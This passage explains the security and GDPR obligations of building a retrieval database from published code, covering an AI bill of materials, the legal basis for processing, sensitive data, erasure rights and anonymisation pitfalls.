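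NCSC-NZ recommends an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the data, models and software in a system. It should include the retrieval database and the embedding model, since an attacker can tamper with either. The guidance links risks that involve deliberate attacks to attack classes in the adversarial machine learning taxonomy by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. The taxonomy gives organisations common terms for reporting attacks, but it isn't a checklist for auditing a database.

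### What data protection law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data even when the person has published it. Code contains names and email addresses in comments and licence notices, and sometimes real customer records in test files.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI in July 2026. They concern model training, so they apply to retrieval databases only by analogy, though the GDPR itself covers both. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) explains that the guidelines also apply to organisations that reuse datasets scraped by others. By the same reasoning, someone who builds a retrieval database from a published dataset can't leave the legal duties to whoever compiled it.

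Anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis. Asking every developer for consent is impractical, so database builders will usually have to rely on "legitimate interest". According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, this requires a three-part test, a detailed public notice and a way for people to object before collection. IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* notes that the duty to keep no more personal data than necessary also includes filtering it out after collection.

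EDPB (2026) says that processing sensitive categories of data, such as health and religion, is prohibited in principle. An earlier court ruling may help a builder who collects a little of this data by accident, but only if they have taken measures to prevent its collection and spread. The builder of an unscreened database would probably not qualify.

People can also demand erasure of their personal data. EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds, including unlawful processing and a successful objection. There are five exceptions, including freedom of expression, legal claims, and research that the erasure would seriously impair. A public research archive might rely on the research exception, but a company's coding assistant would have more difficulty doing so. The organisation must normally respond within a month. It must also tell anyone it has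 passed the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

In 2025, 32 regulators examined how 764 organisations handled deletion requests and rated overall compliance as average. Half of the regulators found that organisations lacked clear procedures for deleting data from backups, according to VinciWorks' *Why Europe’s regulators are turning up the heat*, and restoring a backup sometimes brought deleted data back.

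The regulators also found organisations that used ineffective anonymisation instead of deletion. The builder of a code database can easily make this mistake by replacing a developer's name with a placeholder but keeping a link to the original commit, where anyone can read the name. The builder has to remove the link as well, or delete the entry.
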